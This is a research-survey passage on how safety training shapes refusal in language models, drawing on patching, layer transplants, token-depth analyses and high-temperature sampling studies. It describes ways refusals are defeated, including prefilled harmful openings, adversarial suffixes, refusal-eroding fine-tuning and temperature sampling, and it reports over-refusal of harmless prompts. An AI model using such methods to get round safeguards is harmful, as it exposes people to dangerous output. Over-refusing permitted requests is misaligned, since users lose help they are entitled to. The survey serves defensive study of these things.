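Li and colleagues also found evidence that refusal depends on the middle of the network. They scaled the weights of different ranges of layers and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the models refused. In Llama-2-7b-chat, multiplying the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 had the largest effect, raising refusals from 169 to 297. In Phi-3-mini, the most sensitive range was layers 11 to 15. Freezing such layers during later fine-tuning also protected refusal. After one kind of fine-tuning that erodes refusal,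 Llama-2 answered 58.9% of harmful requests if all its weights could change and 6.7% if these layers were frozen.

By contrast, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found larger relative weight changes in deeper layers when it compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the untuned model in the RealSafe pair, before and after a different kind of safety training. However, a large weight change doesn't necessarily have a large effect on behaviour. This method also trained the model through an extra classifier that predicted safety from the model's internal state, which may have shifted the changes towards the output.

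### Swapping activations while a model runs

Activation patching changes a model's activations without changing its weights. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards what the first prompt would produce, the activation carries some of the information that differs between the two prompts. For example, inserting an activation from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" may make "Paris" more likely.

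To study refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran models on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and inserted the harmless prompt's residual stream into the harmful run, one layer at a time. They measured the gap $g$ between the logits of the likeliest refusing token and the likeliest complying token. The effect of patching layer $l$ is

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{harmful}}}{g_{\text{harmless}} - g_{\text{harmful}}}$$

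Suppose the gap is 3 on the harmful prompt and −5 on the harmless one. If the patch lowers the harmful run's gap to −1, the effect is (−1 − 3)/(−5 − 3), or 0.5, so the patch moved the model halfway to the harmless behaviour. An effect of 0 means the patch left the gap unchanged, and a negative effect means it made refusal more likely.

This method favours late layers. Suppose a model decides to refuse a harmful request at layer 10, and a researcher patches only the last token of the prompt, using an activation from a harmless prompt. After a patch at layer 5, attention can still bring in the harmful request from earlier positions, and the model can still decide to refuse at layer 10. After a patch at layer 30, the inserted vector already contains the harmless prompt's result, and few layers remain to change it. The general reason, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that a patched activation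 carries the work of every earlier layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the residual stream at the last token as a full bottleneck, because every update to that position passes through it. We should therefore expect a late peak almost wherever the decision happens.

Patching the output of a single component avoids some of this problem, because that output contains only what the component adds. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched the outputs of single attention heads in a Llama model. Only heads in late layers changed any refusals into answers. The most effective head did so for just 3 of 49 wrongly refused requests, and no head did so for any of 10 harmful ones. So these late heads have some influence on over-refusal, but no single head controls it.

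### Three ways to train the same models

Nguyen and colleagues used patching to compare training methods. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways: with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, and with ORPO. In reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, the example answers first explain why a request is safe or harmful. The table shows two percentages for each model. The first is the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. The second is the over-refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, measured by matching stock phrases.

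| Model | Untuned | Supervised | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO, the only preference method of the three, gave the lowest attack success in every model. But after ORPO training, the models refused about a third of harmless prompts, far more than before. Supervised fine-tuning made all three models refuse even more harmless prompts and protected them less against attacks.

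ORPO's lead may come partly from its training data. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO requires preference pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the BeaverTails prompts to the original dataset and trained on 11,179 prompts. They don't mention any Alpaca prompts in describing this set. If there were none, ORPO trained entirely on safety data, compared with a fifth of the data for the supervised methods, and that difference could lower attack success regardless of the loss function.

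The patching effects peaked in late layers in all nine tuned models, which covered three methods and three base models. Attack success in those nine ranged from 3.4% to 47.8%, which counts against the idea that late-layer control makes refusal fragile. If the late peak is mostly a product of patching, as the bottleneck argument suggests, it would be of little use for distinguishing robust models from fragile ones.

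The methods differed more in which components mattered. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect came from one attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented tuning, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma after ORPO, every component Nguyen and colleagues tested promoted refusal by a similar amount. These components are all in late layers because they tested only the five layers with the largest effects in each model. Gemma's ranking after ORPO was also unstable, with an average rank correlation of only 0.39 between the original order and the order when the prompts were resampled.

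### The three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues concluded from these results that none of the three methods meets all three of their goals for safety training: refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should not damage other abilities, and small local edits should be able to correct mistakes such as over-refusal.

The first and third goals conflict. If many components each contribute a little to refusal, changing one of them has little effect, and the others may compensate. For example, in Gemma after ORPO, over-refusal rose from 30.8% to 33.2% when a single attention head was steered away from refusal. Steering the whole residual stream in five layers reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

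The second goal seems to depend more on the model than on the training. After all three kinds of training, steering Llama towards refusal ruined its score on a 200-question sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After supervised fine-tuning, for instance, it fell from 35.5% to zero. Gemma's scores stayed roughly level after all three. Nguyen and colleagues count ORPO's over-refusal as a failure of this goal, but their definition doesn't include over-refusal, and supervised fine-tuning caused more of it. By their definition, Gemma after ORPO meets the first two goals and misses only the third. The trade-off is therefore a pattern in nine small models, not a general law, though the conflict between spreading refusal out and correcting it locally would probably appear in other models too.

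### Deciding in the middle and wording at the end

Transplanting tests which weights are enough to make an untuned model refuse, while patching tests which activations carry the difference between refusing and answering in a model that already refuses. Both results could be right if training mainly changes how the middle layers recognize a request and determine whether to refuse it, and the late layers then turn that result into words.

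The Llama transplant offers the best support for this. The hybrid refused 18 of 30 TwinPrompt requests with tuned weights in only the first half of its layers and no safety tuning in the last 16. Those late layers could evidently already produce a refusal once they received the right signal, which is plausible because pretraining text contains many people declining to do things. Patching would still find large effects in such layers, because the decision passes through them on its way to the output.

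Research on the refusal direction also separates the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions become nearly unrelated in deep layers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that interventions on the refusal direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, worked best at layer 10. Layer 7 separated harmful from harmless prompts more sharply, but no strength of intervention there could both remove refusals and create them. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT were easiest to tell apart at layer 20. Ablating features at layer 31 changed the style of the answers from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

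Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result by steering two groups of five layers. The first group had the largest refusal direction relative to the activations, and the second had the largest patching effects. In Gemma after reasoning-augmented tuning, steering the first group (layers 22 to 26 of 42) cut attack success from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering the second, later group cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The comparison may favor the first group, which was chosen for its large vectors. If the steering vectors kept their relative sizes, as the paper's notation suggests, that group was steered more strongly.

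Carrying the refusal signal from the middle layers to the late ones may also take more than one pass through the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. Adding a harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, briefly made refusal tokens more likely, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding it again at every generated token recovered about 65% of refusals. In that model, the mid-network signal has to persist while the answer is being written, so an early decision followed by late wording is not a full account of refusal.

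The RealSafe pair fits the account less well than the Llama pair, because the second half of its network restored more refusals than the first half did. RealSafe-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and its later layers may have learned to produce reasoning that leads to a refusal. Zong and colleagues did not test this. They also did not put untuned weights into the tuned model, a test that would show whether layers 8 to 11 are necessary for refusal or only contribute to it.

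The two kinds of method have disagreed before. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to find where the language model GPT-J stores 652 facts, then changed those facts by editing the model's weights. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. So a late patching peak is a poor guide to which weights safety training changed or which a developer should protect.

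Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, brings the two methods closer together by patching activations from a tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its pretrained version. The largest effect was at layer 8 of 16. The test used only 80 pairs of answers and measured general human preferences, not refusal. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as trained with supervised fine-tuning in one place and with DPO in another. Zong and colleagues plan to add activation patching to their transplants. If the account above is right, patching a Llama hybrid that has only the tuned first half should still show a late peak, in layers that safety training did not change.

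## Why refusal training changes mainly the first words of an answer

A base model can already produce refusals, like the untuned late layers in the Llama transplant, and it will usually finish one if someone writes the first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues used this to argue that training mainly changes an answer's first few tokens. They said this shallowness helps explain why adversarial suffixes, random sampling and further fine-tuning can all defeat refusals.

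### Comparing tuned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 as the judge. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then began the base models' answers with such refusal openings and let the models continue. The table shows how often the base models' answers were harmful.

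| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Training could therefore make a base model look safe just by making a few opening words more probable. To see whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat and base models' predictions differ at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $h$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

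$$D(k) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D$ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one refusing and one complying, and the base model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.3. The divergence is 1.14 if the chat model gives that token a probability of 0.99, and about 0.006 if the chat model gives it 0.35.

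In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. However, these measurements don't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat training changes much more than refusal. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between tuned and base models also shrank as ordinary answers went on.

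Qi and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one. With five tokens, 42.1% of the completed answers were harmful, meaning they got the judge's highest harm score. With forty, the figure was 57.0%. Most of the protection was gone within five tokens, but 43% of answers still scored below the maximum after forty, so refusal training had some effect beyond the opening words.

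The weakness later in the answer doesn't seem to come from a failure to represent harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm became easier to detect in a model's internal states as a harmful answer continued. The signal was clear only at inserted tokens of the kind that normally open the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the words of the answer.

### Training on refusals that begin late

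Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun to help because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example answers don't start on a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there is almost never a harmful opening for training to penalize.

They therefore wrote examples for 256 harmful instructions in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise after a random number of harmful tokens, up to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve its other behaviour. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, except in the last row, which uses another set of requests, MaliciousInstruct.

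| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many sampled answers | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst of many sampled answers, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's divergence from the base model at later positions also rose, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the experiment compared this model with the original one, so it can't separate the effect of the harmful openings from that of extra practice at refusing.

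Other training methods also reach deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a staged version. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reported that divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the answer. How far training reaches into an answer thus depends on the method, and even standard DPO suppresses unsafe text some way in.

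### Protecting the first five tokens

If refusal depends mostly on the opening tokens, protecting those tokens during later fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples without this protection, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

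They then changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's usual gradient is multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ is the model during it. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more probable. Once the log-probability has risen by 2, the weight is 0.04 if $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.90 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. In the experiments, $\beta_t$ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so only the opening was tightly constrained.

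Controlling the first five tokens with this loss kept most of the model's safety and let it learn its new task. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on Llama, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.9% of the time on Gemma, compared with 81.6%. Using the weak setting at every position left Llama's rate at 86.2%. Using the strong setting at every position cut it to 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned that way on mathematics problems solved 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

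The results for harmless fine-tuning are weaker evidence, because the constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. After ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries, attack success was 23.4%. It was 3.8% with the gradual start alone and 23.1% with the constraint alone, so in that case the drop came from the gradual start. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) builds on the constraint by choosing which tokens to protect based on how much the chat and base models disagree about them.

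### Why later tokens yield little gradient

These experiments show that refusal depends heavily on the opening, but they don't explain why training produces this pattern. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace it to the base model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. Formally, a base model has this property on a dataset if, for every text in the dataset and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. In a finite text, $t_c$ could lie beyond the last token, so the condition matters only if $t_c$ comes early.

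Training has little effect on tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty. With two possible tokens, the slope of one token's probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both use $\log p$, whose slope is $1 - p$, or 0.5 and 0.01 at those values. If the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal once the first words are given, training changes those later tokens little.

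With a full vocabulary, the slopes form a matrix $A$, the softmax Jacobian. Its entries give the effect of each logit on each token's probability. Lyu and colleagues bound its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\lVert A \rVert^2 \le 1 - p_y^2 < 2\epsilon$$

Here $p_y > 1 - \epsilon$ is the probability of the actual next token, and the last step follows because $1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 = 2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is $A$ times the gradient of the logits. If the logit gradient is at most a constant $C$, the gradient of the probabilities is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and the gradient of $\log p_y$ is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. DPO's gradient combines such terms for the refusal and the harmful answer, so a similar bound applies to it.

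The theorem extends this from the first training step to a whole run. One small step can change the late predictions only slightly, so they remain nearly certain, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, and the same argument applies to the next step. After $K$ steps, the late predictions are still close to the base model's, even though the early tokens' gradients have changed weights that all positions share.

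The theorem covers only runs in which the weights move a limited total distance, because the largest learning rate it allows is proportional to $1/K$. It also assumes that training succeeds on the opening tokens, and proves only that the model's predictions for later tokens change little.

### How certain the later tokens really are

Lyu and colleagues checked the premise on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled around 0.5, which is far from certainty. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound becomes $\lVert A \rVert < 1$, which any set of probabilities satisfies, so the theorem no longer restricts anything.

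The slope of $\log p$ leads to the same conclusion. If $p$ averages 0.5 at late positions, the slope, $1 - p$, also averages 0.5. The slope at an opening token can't exceed 1, so by this measure an opening token's signal is at most twice as strong as an average later token's. A 200-token answer also has far more later tokens than opening ones.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and describe the measurement as support for a "soft" version of their assumption. They point out that many continuations can mean the same thing. After "I cannot", for example, "fulfill" and "help" might split the probability, although both continue a refusal. Any gradient there would affect which wording the model uses, but not whether it refuses.

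The relevant probability is therefore that the answer remains a refusal in any wording, and this seems to be close to 1. When their answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers only 1% to 2% of the time. This makes the explanation plausible for the choice between refusing and complying, even though the theorem's condition fails for individual tokens.

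Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that tokens contribute nothing to the training gradient once an answer's harm is decided. The proof uses a martingale decomposition, which splits the harm of a whole answer into the change in expected harm at each token. If the expected harm is 0.02 after a refusal's opening and stays at 0.02 whichever token comes next, that token contributes nothing to the gradient. This account suits training that scores whole answers for harm better than it suits supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the probability of every word in its examples.

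The data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut preference datasets off at various points and trained models on what remained. They found that the signal distinguishing preferred answers often lies in the early tokens. (Their first author, Xuan Qi, is not the Xiangyu Qi who led the work on token depth.)

### Returning to a refusal from any point

If models tend to continue what they have begun, later parts of an answer are weak points as well as the start. Lyu and colleagues found that a short stretch of harmful text can turn an answer harmful even after a long refusal.

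They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from this. For each example, they considered 32 random points in a refusal where harmful text might appear, picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained it to refuse from there. They compared the result with two other models trained on the same 256 instructions, one with ordinary refusals and the other, following Qi and colleagues, with refusals that come after a harmful opening. The table gives attack success rates with 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

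| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3%, 84.3% | 76.6%, 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8%, 20.9% | 18.4%, 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 6.5%, 21.2% | 2.7%, 5.9% |

The first row provides the comparison missing from the earlier experiment. Extra training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the benefit must come from the harmful openings in the training data. Learning to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer also partly helped the model recover from harmful text further in.

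The benefit of searching for the worst point is less clear, because Lyu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen points. With Gemma-2-9B, the new method did worse against harmful openings than training on recovery from the start (13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens). On Llama, it reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, but they compared it only with the original model.

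The rates in the table also depend on a crude judge, which counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase. Garbled or harmless text would therefore count as a successful attack. Lyu and colleagues report no over-refusal rates, although training a model to start refusing at any point in an answer could plausibly make it refuse more harmless requests.

### Whether position alone weakens learning

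Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the gradient weakens at later positions regardless of what the text says. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients as they pass through attention. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it.

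The first argument is doubtful. When a transformer trains on a written answer, it processes all positions in parallel through the same number of layers, so a later token depends on more text but not on a longer chain of layers. The second effect is real, but it also occurs in pretraining, and pretrained models still learn to predict words deep into a text.

Refusals that begin late in an answer can help distinguish the two explanations. If position alone weakened the gradient, a refusal that starts 100 tokens into an answer should be hard to learn. Under Lyu and colleagues' account, it should be easy to learn, because the model gives a refusal there a low probability, which makes the gradient large. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 instructions to teach such refusals, which favours the second account. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data produces its largest gradients at the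 first tokens, which supports the same account. They attribute this to the high probability the chat model gives to phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the new data lacked.

Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by counting "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the chat model. Some tokens must be base-favored wherever the two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to one. In harmful contexts the count fell from 45 early in the answer to 35 later, and most of these tokens were punctuation or formatting. They also compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with the chat version of Llama-3, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

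In a more informative test, they lowered the logits of base-favored tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating, in proportion to the gap between the base and chat models. This exaggerates whatever chat training had changed. Attack success after four tokens of a compliant opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The intervention would have had nothing to exaggerate if the two models had agreed completely after the opening. So chat training does leave a push towards refusal later in the answer, but it is often too weak to change the outcome.

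Bach and colleagues also trained models to behave this way without the extra computation. Attack success after a compliant opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell to 0.5%, about the same as the 0.8% they measured for Qi and colleagues' late refusals. The method's success therefore gives little reason to prefer the theory behind it.

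### How one unlikely token changes an answer

If the opening largely decides the outcome, a single unlikely token at the start can change the whole answer. Let $q$ be the probability that a sampled answer does not open as a refusal, $a$ the probability of harm if it doesn't, and $b$ the probability of harm if it does. The query risk, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a given request is harmful, is then

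$$r = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

In the earlier three-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases $q$ from 6% to 26%. If $b$ is zero and $a$ is 42%, the rate Qi and colleagues found after five harmful tokens, the query risk rises from about 2.7% to 11%. In a test that used greedy decoding, the measured risk would be zero.

Training on late refusals reduces $a$. Qi and colleagues measured 2.8% after this training. With that value, the same example gives a query risk of 0.2% at $T = 1$ and 0.7% at $T = 2$, although the opening is as likely to go wrong as before. These figures are illustrative, since an answer that opens with "Sure" differs from one that already contains five harmful tokens, and some unusual openings still lead to refusals.

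For the sampling results in their table, Qi and colleagues drew one answer to each request at each of many decoding settings, with temperatures up to 1, and scored only the worst answer, so the results don't measure query risk. With 50 independent draws, a query risk of 1.6% on every request would produce a rate of about 55%, close to the 54.9% they reported before the extra training.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an early choice affects the rest of the answer. The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a decision to comply or refuse before its reply, then sampled 12 answers to each of 104 harmful requests at varied settings. The decision rarely differed from the model's decision under greedy decoding. When it changed to "comply", about two-thirds of the replies were harmful, compared with almost none when it stayed at "refuse". In a separate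 test on harmful conversations, replacing the decision with "refuse" made every reply safe, and replacing it with "comply" removed most of the protection, which shows that the early choice causes the outcome.

Even so, no more than 9% of the requests produced a harmful answer in any of the 12 attempts. An early token can control the whole answer and still rarely go wrong, so a refusal's dependence on its first few tokens does not alone show how often sampling will defeat it. The explicit decision probably also gives the early choice more influence than it has in ordinary answers, because the prompt required the reply to be consistent with that decision.

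## Seven models sampled at high temperature

How often sampling defeats a refusal depends on how far the refusing token leads its rivals. Suppose only two tokens can open an answer, and the refusing one leads the complying one by 4 logits. At temperature $T$, the complying token has probability

$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4/T}}$$

This probability is zero under greedy decoding, 1.8% at $T = 1$, 6.5% at $T = 1.5$ and 11.9% at $T = 2$. With a lead of only 1 logit, the probability is 27% at $T = 1$ and rises to 38% at $T = 2$. A higher temperature therefore multiplies the risk most for refusals that were fairly secure at lower temperatures.

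In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that changing only the decoding settings could stop open models of the time from refusing. Howard and colleagues measured how well refusals hold up in seven open models, most of them much newer.

### How many refusals survive

The test used 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350. The WildJailbreak prompts were plain requests, without the disguises found elsewhere in that dataset, so the experiment tests the effect of sampling rather than of jailbreak prompts.

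Howard and colleagues recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten answers to every prompt at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, 96.8% of greedy refusals remained refusals at $T = 1$, 95.1% at $T = 1.5$ and 91.9% at $T = 2$.

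The table gives two percentages for each model and temperature. The first is the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that the model also refused in a single sampled answer, averaged over the three datasets. The second is the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 / 17.2 | 92.8 / 21.7 | 91.5 / 25.1 |
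| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4 / 10.9 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 93.3 / 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9 / 14.2 | 94.4 / 18.6 | 86.7 / 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6 / 10.5 | 96.3 / 15.8 | 94.6 / 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2 / 16.9 | 92.0 / 25.8 | 88.3 / 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4 / 6.8 | 97.4 / 10.1 | 96.5 / 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 / 3.2 | 97.9 / 5.9 | 92.2 / 15.6 |

A temperature of 2 is well above normal use. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 for eight open models. But even at $T = 1$, ten tries produced a non-refusal for 3% to 17% of refused prompts.

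The failures cluster on certain prompts. At $T = 2$, 6.2% of Qwen2.5's answers to the harmful prompts it had refused were coherent non-refusals. If every one of those prompts carried the same risk, about 47% of them would produce at least one non-refusal in ten tries, but only 25% did. Most of the prompts must therefore carry a below-average risk, and a minority a much higher one.

The models are hard to rank because they used different truncation rules. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 used top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$, while Qwen3.8 and the Gemma models used 0.95. In the example with a lead of 4 logits, the refusing token has a probability of 88% at $T = 2$, so a threshold of 0.8 removes the complying token and a threshold of 0.95 keeps it. This may partly explain why Qwen3.8 lost more refusals than the two smaller Qwen models. The threshold can't be the only factor, since Gemma-4-12B also used 0.95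 and lost the fewest refusals.

Raising only the temperature on Llama, with its default truncation, mostly produced broken text (70.5% of answers in a pilot run at $T = 1.5$ and 99.97% at $T = 2$). Howard and colleagues therefore switched Llama to p-less sampling, which has no fixed threshold and adapts to how spread out the probabilities are.

The draws within each of the ten runs also seem not to be fully independent. Gemma-4-E4B's survival rate on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.1 points between runs, while independent draws on its 967 refused prompts would give about 1.1. This is possibly because each run reused the same random seed for every prompt, so similar prompts received similar draws. Averaging the ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points, but gaps of two or three points between models still mean little.

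### What a lost refusal means

The survival rate falls when sampling turns a greedy refusal into an answer, but it doesn't rise when sampling turns a greedy answer into a refusal. The same paper also reports overall refusal rates, which reflect both kinds of change. Averaged over the 21 combinations, the models refused 87.7% of harmful prompts under greedy decoding and 84.8% at $T = 2$. The net drop was about 3 points, even though 8.1% of greedy refusals disappeared.

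Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding were harmless, so losing those refusals was an improvement. For example, Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at $T = 2$.

Broken text counts as a lost refusal in the survival rate but not as a non-refusal in the any-of-ten figures. Qwen3.8 produced the most, in up to 7.2% of its answers on WildJailbreak, so part of the sharp drop in its survival rate at $T = 2$ comes from incoherence rather than compliance.

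A coherent non-refusal may be harmless, because the model may give general information or a safer alternative. Among refused prompts, Howard and colleagues report harmfulness only for 31 where the greedy answer began as if complying and then declined. Of 310 samples for these prompts at $T = 2$, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. The group is too small and unusual to yield a general rate, but it shows that counting non-refusals can greatly overstate harm. On prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, sampling at $T = 2$ produced harmful answers only 0.7% to 1.4% of the time.

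The gap can be large in other experiments too. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, drew 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from Llama-2-7B-Chat at $T = 0.8$. Phrase-matching found at least one apparent success for every request. When a language model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were, it found at least one success for 50% of requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Some answers without refusal phrases were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

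The classifiers in the seven-model study did better than phrase-matching, but they tended to label too many answers as refusals. Three authors labelled 50 answers by hand, and the majority label matched the classifiers' on 45. In the other five, the classifiers labelled the answer a refusal and most of the human labellers did not. This bias could hide cases where sampling turned a refusal into a non-refusal. It could also have added some non-refusals to the original set of greedy refusals, which would make refusal look less stable than it is.

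### Other ways to say no

Qwen2.5's sampled answers to the harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding suggest that its refusals don't depend on one particular opening. If they did, sampling a different opening would usually eliminate the refusal.

| Sampled answer | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
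| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Broken or unclear text | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

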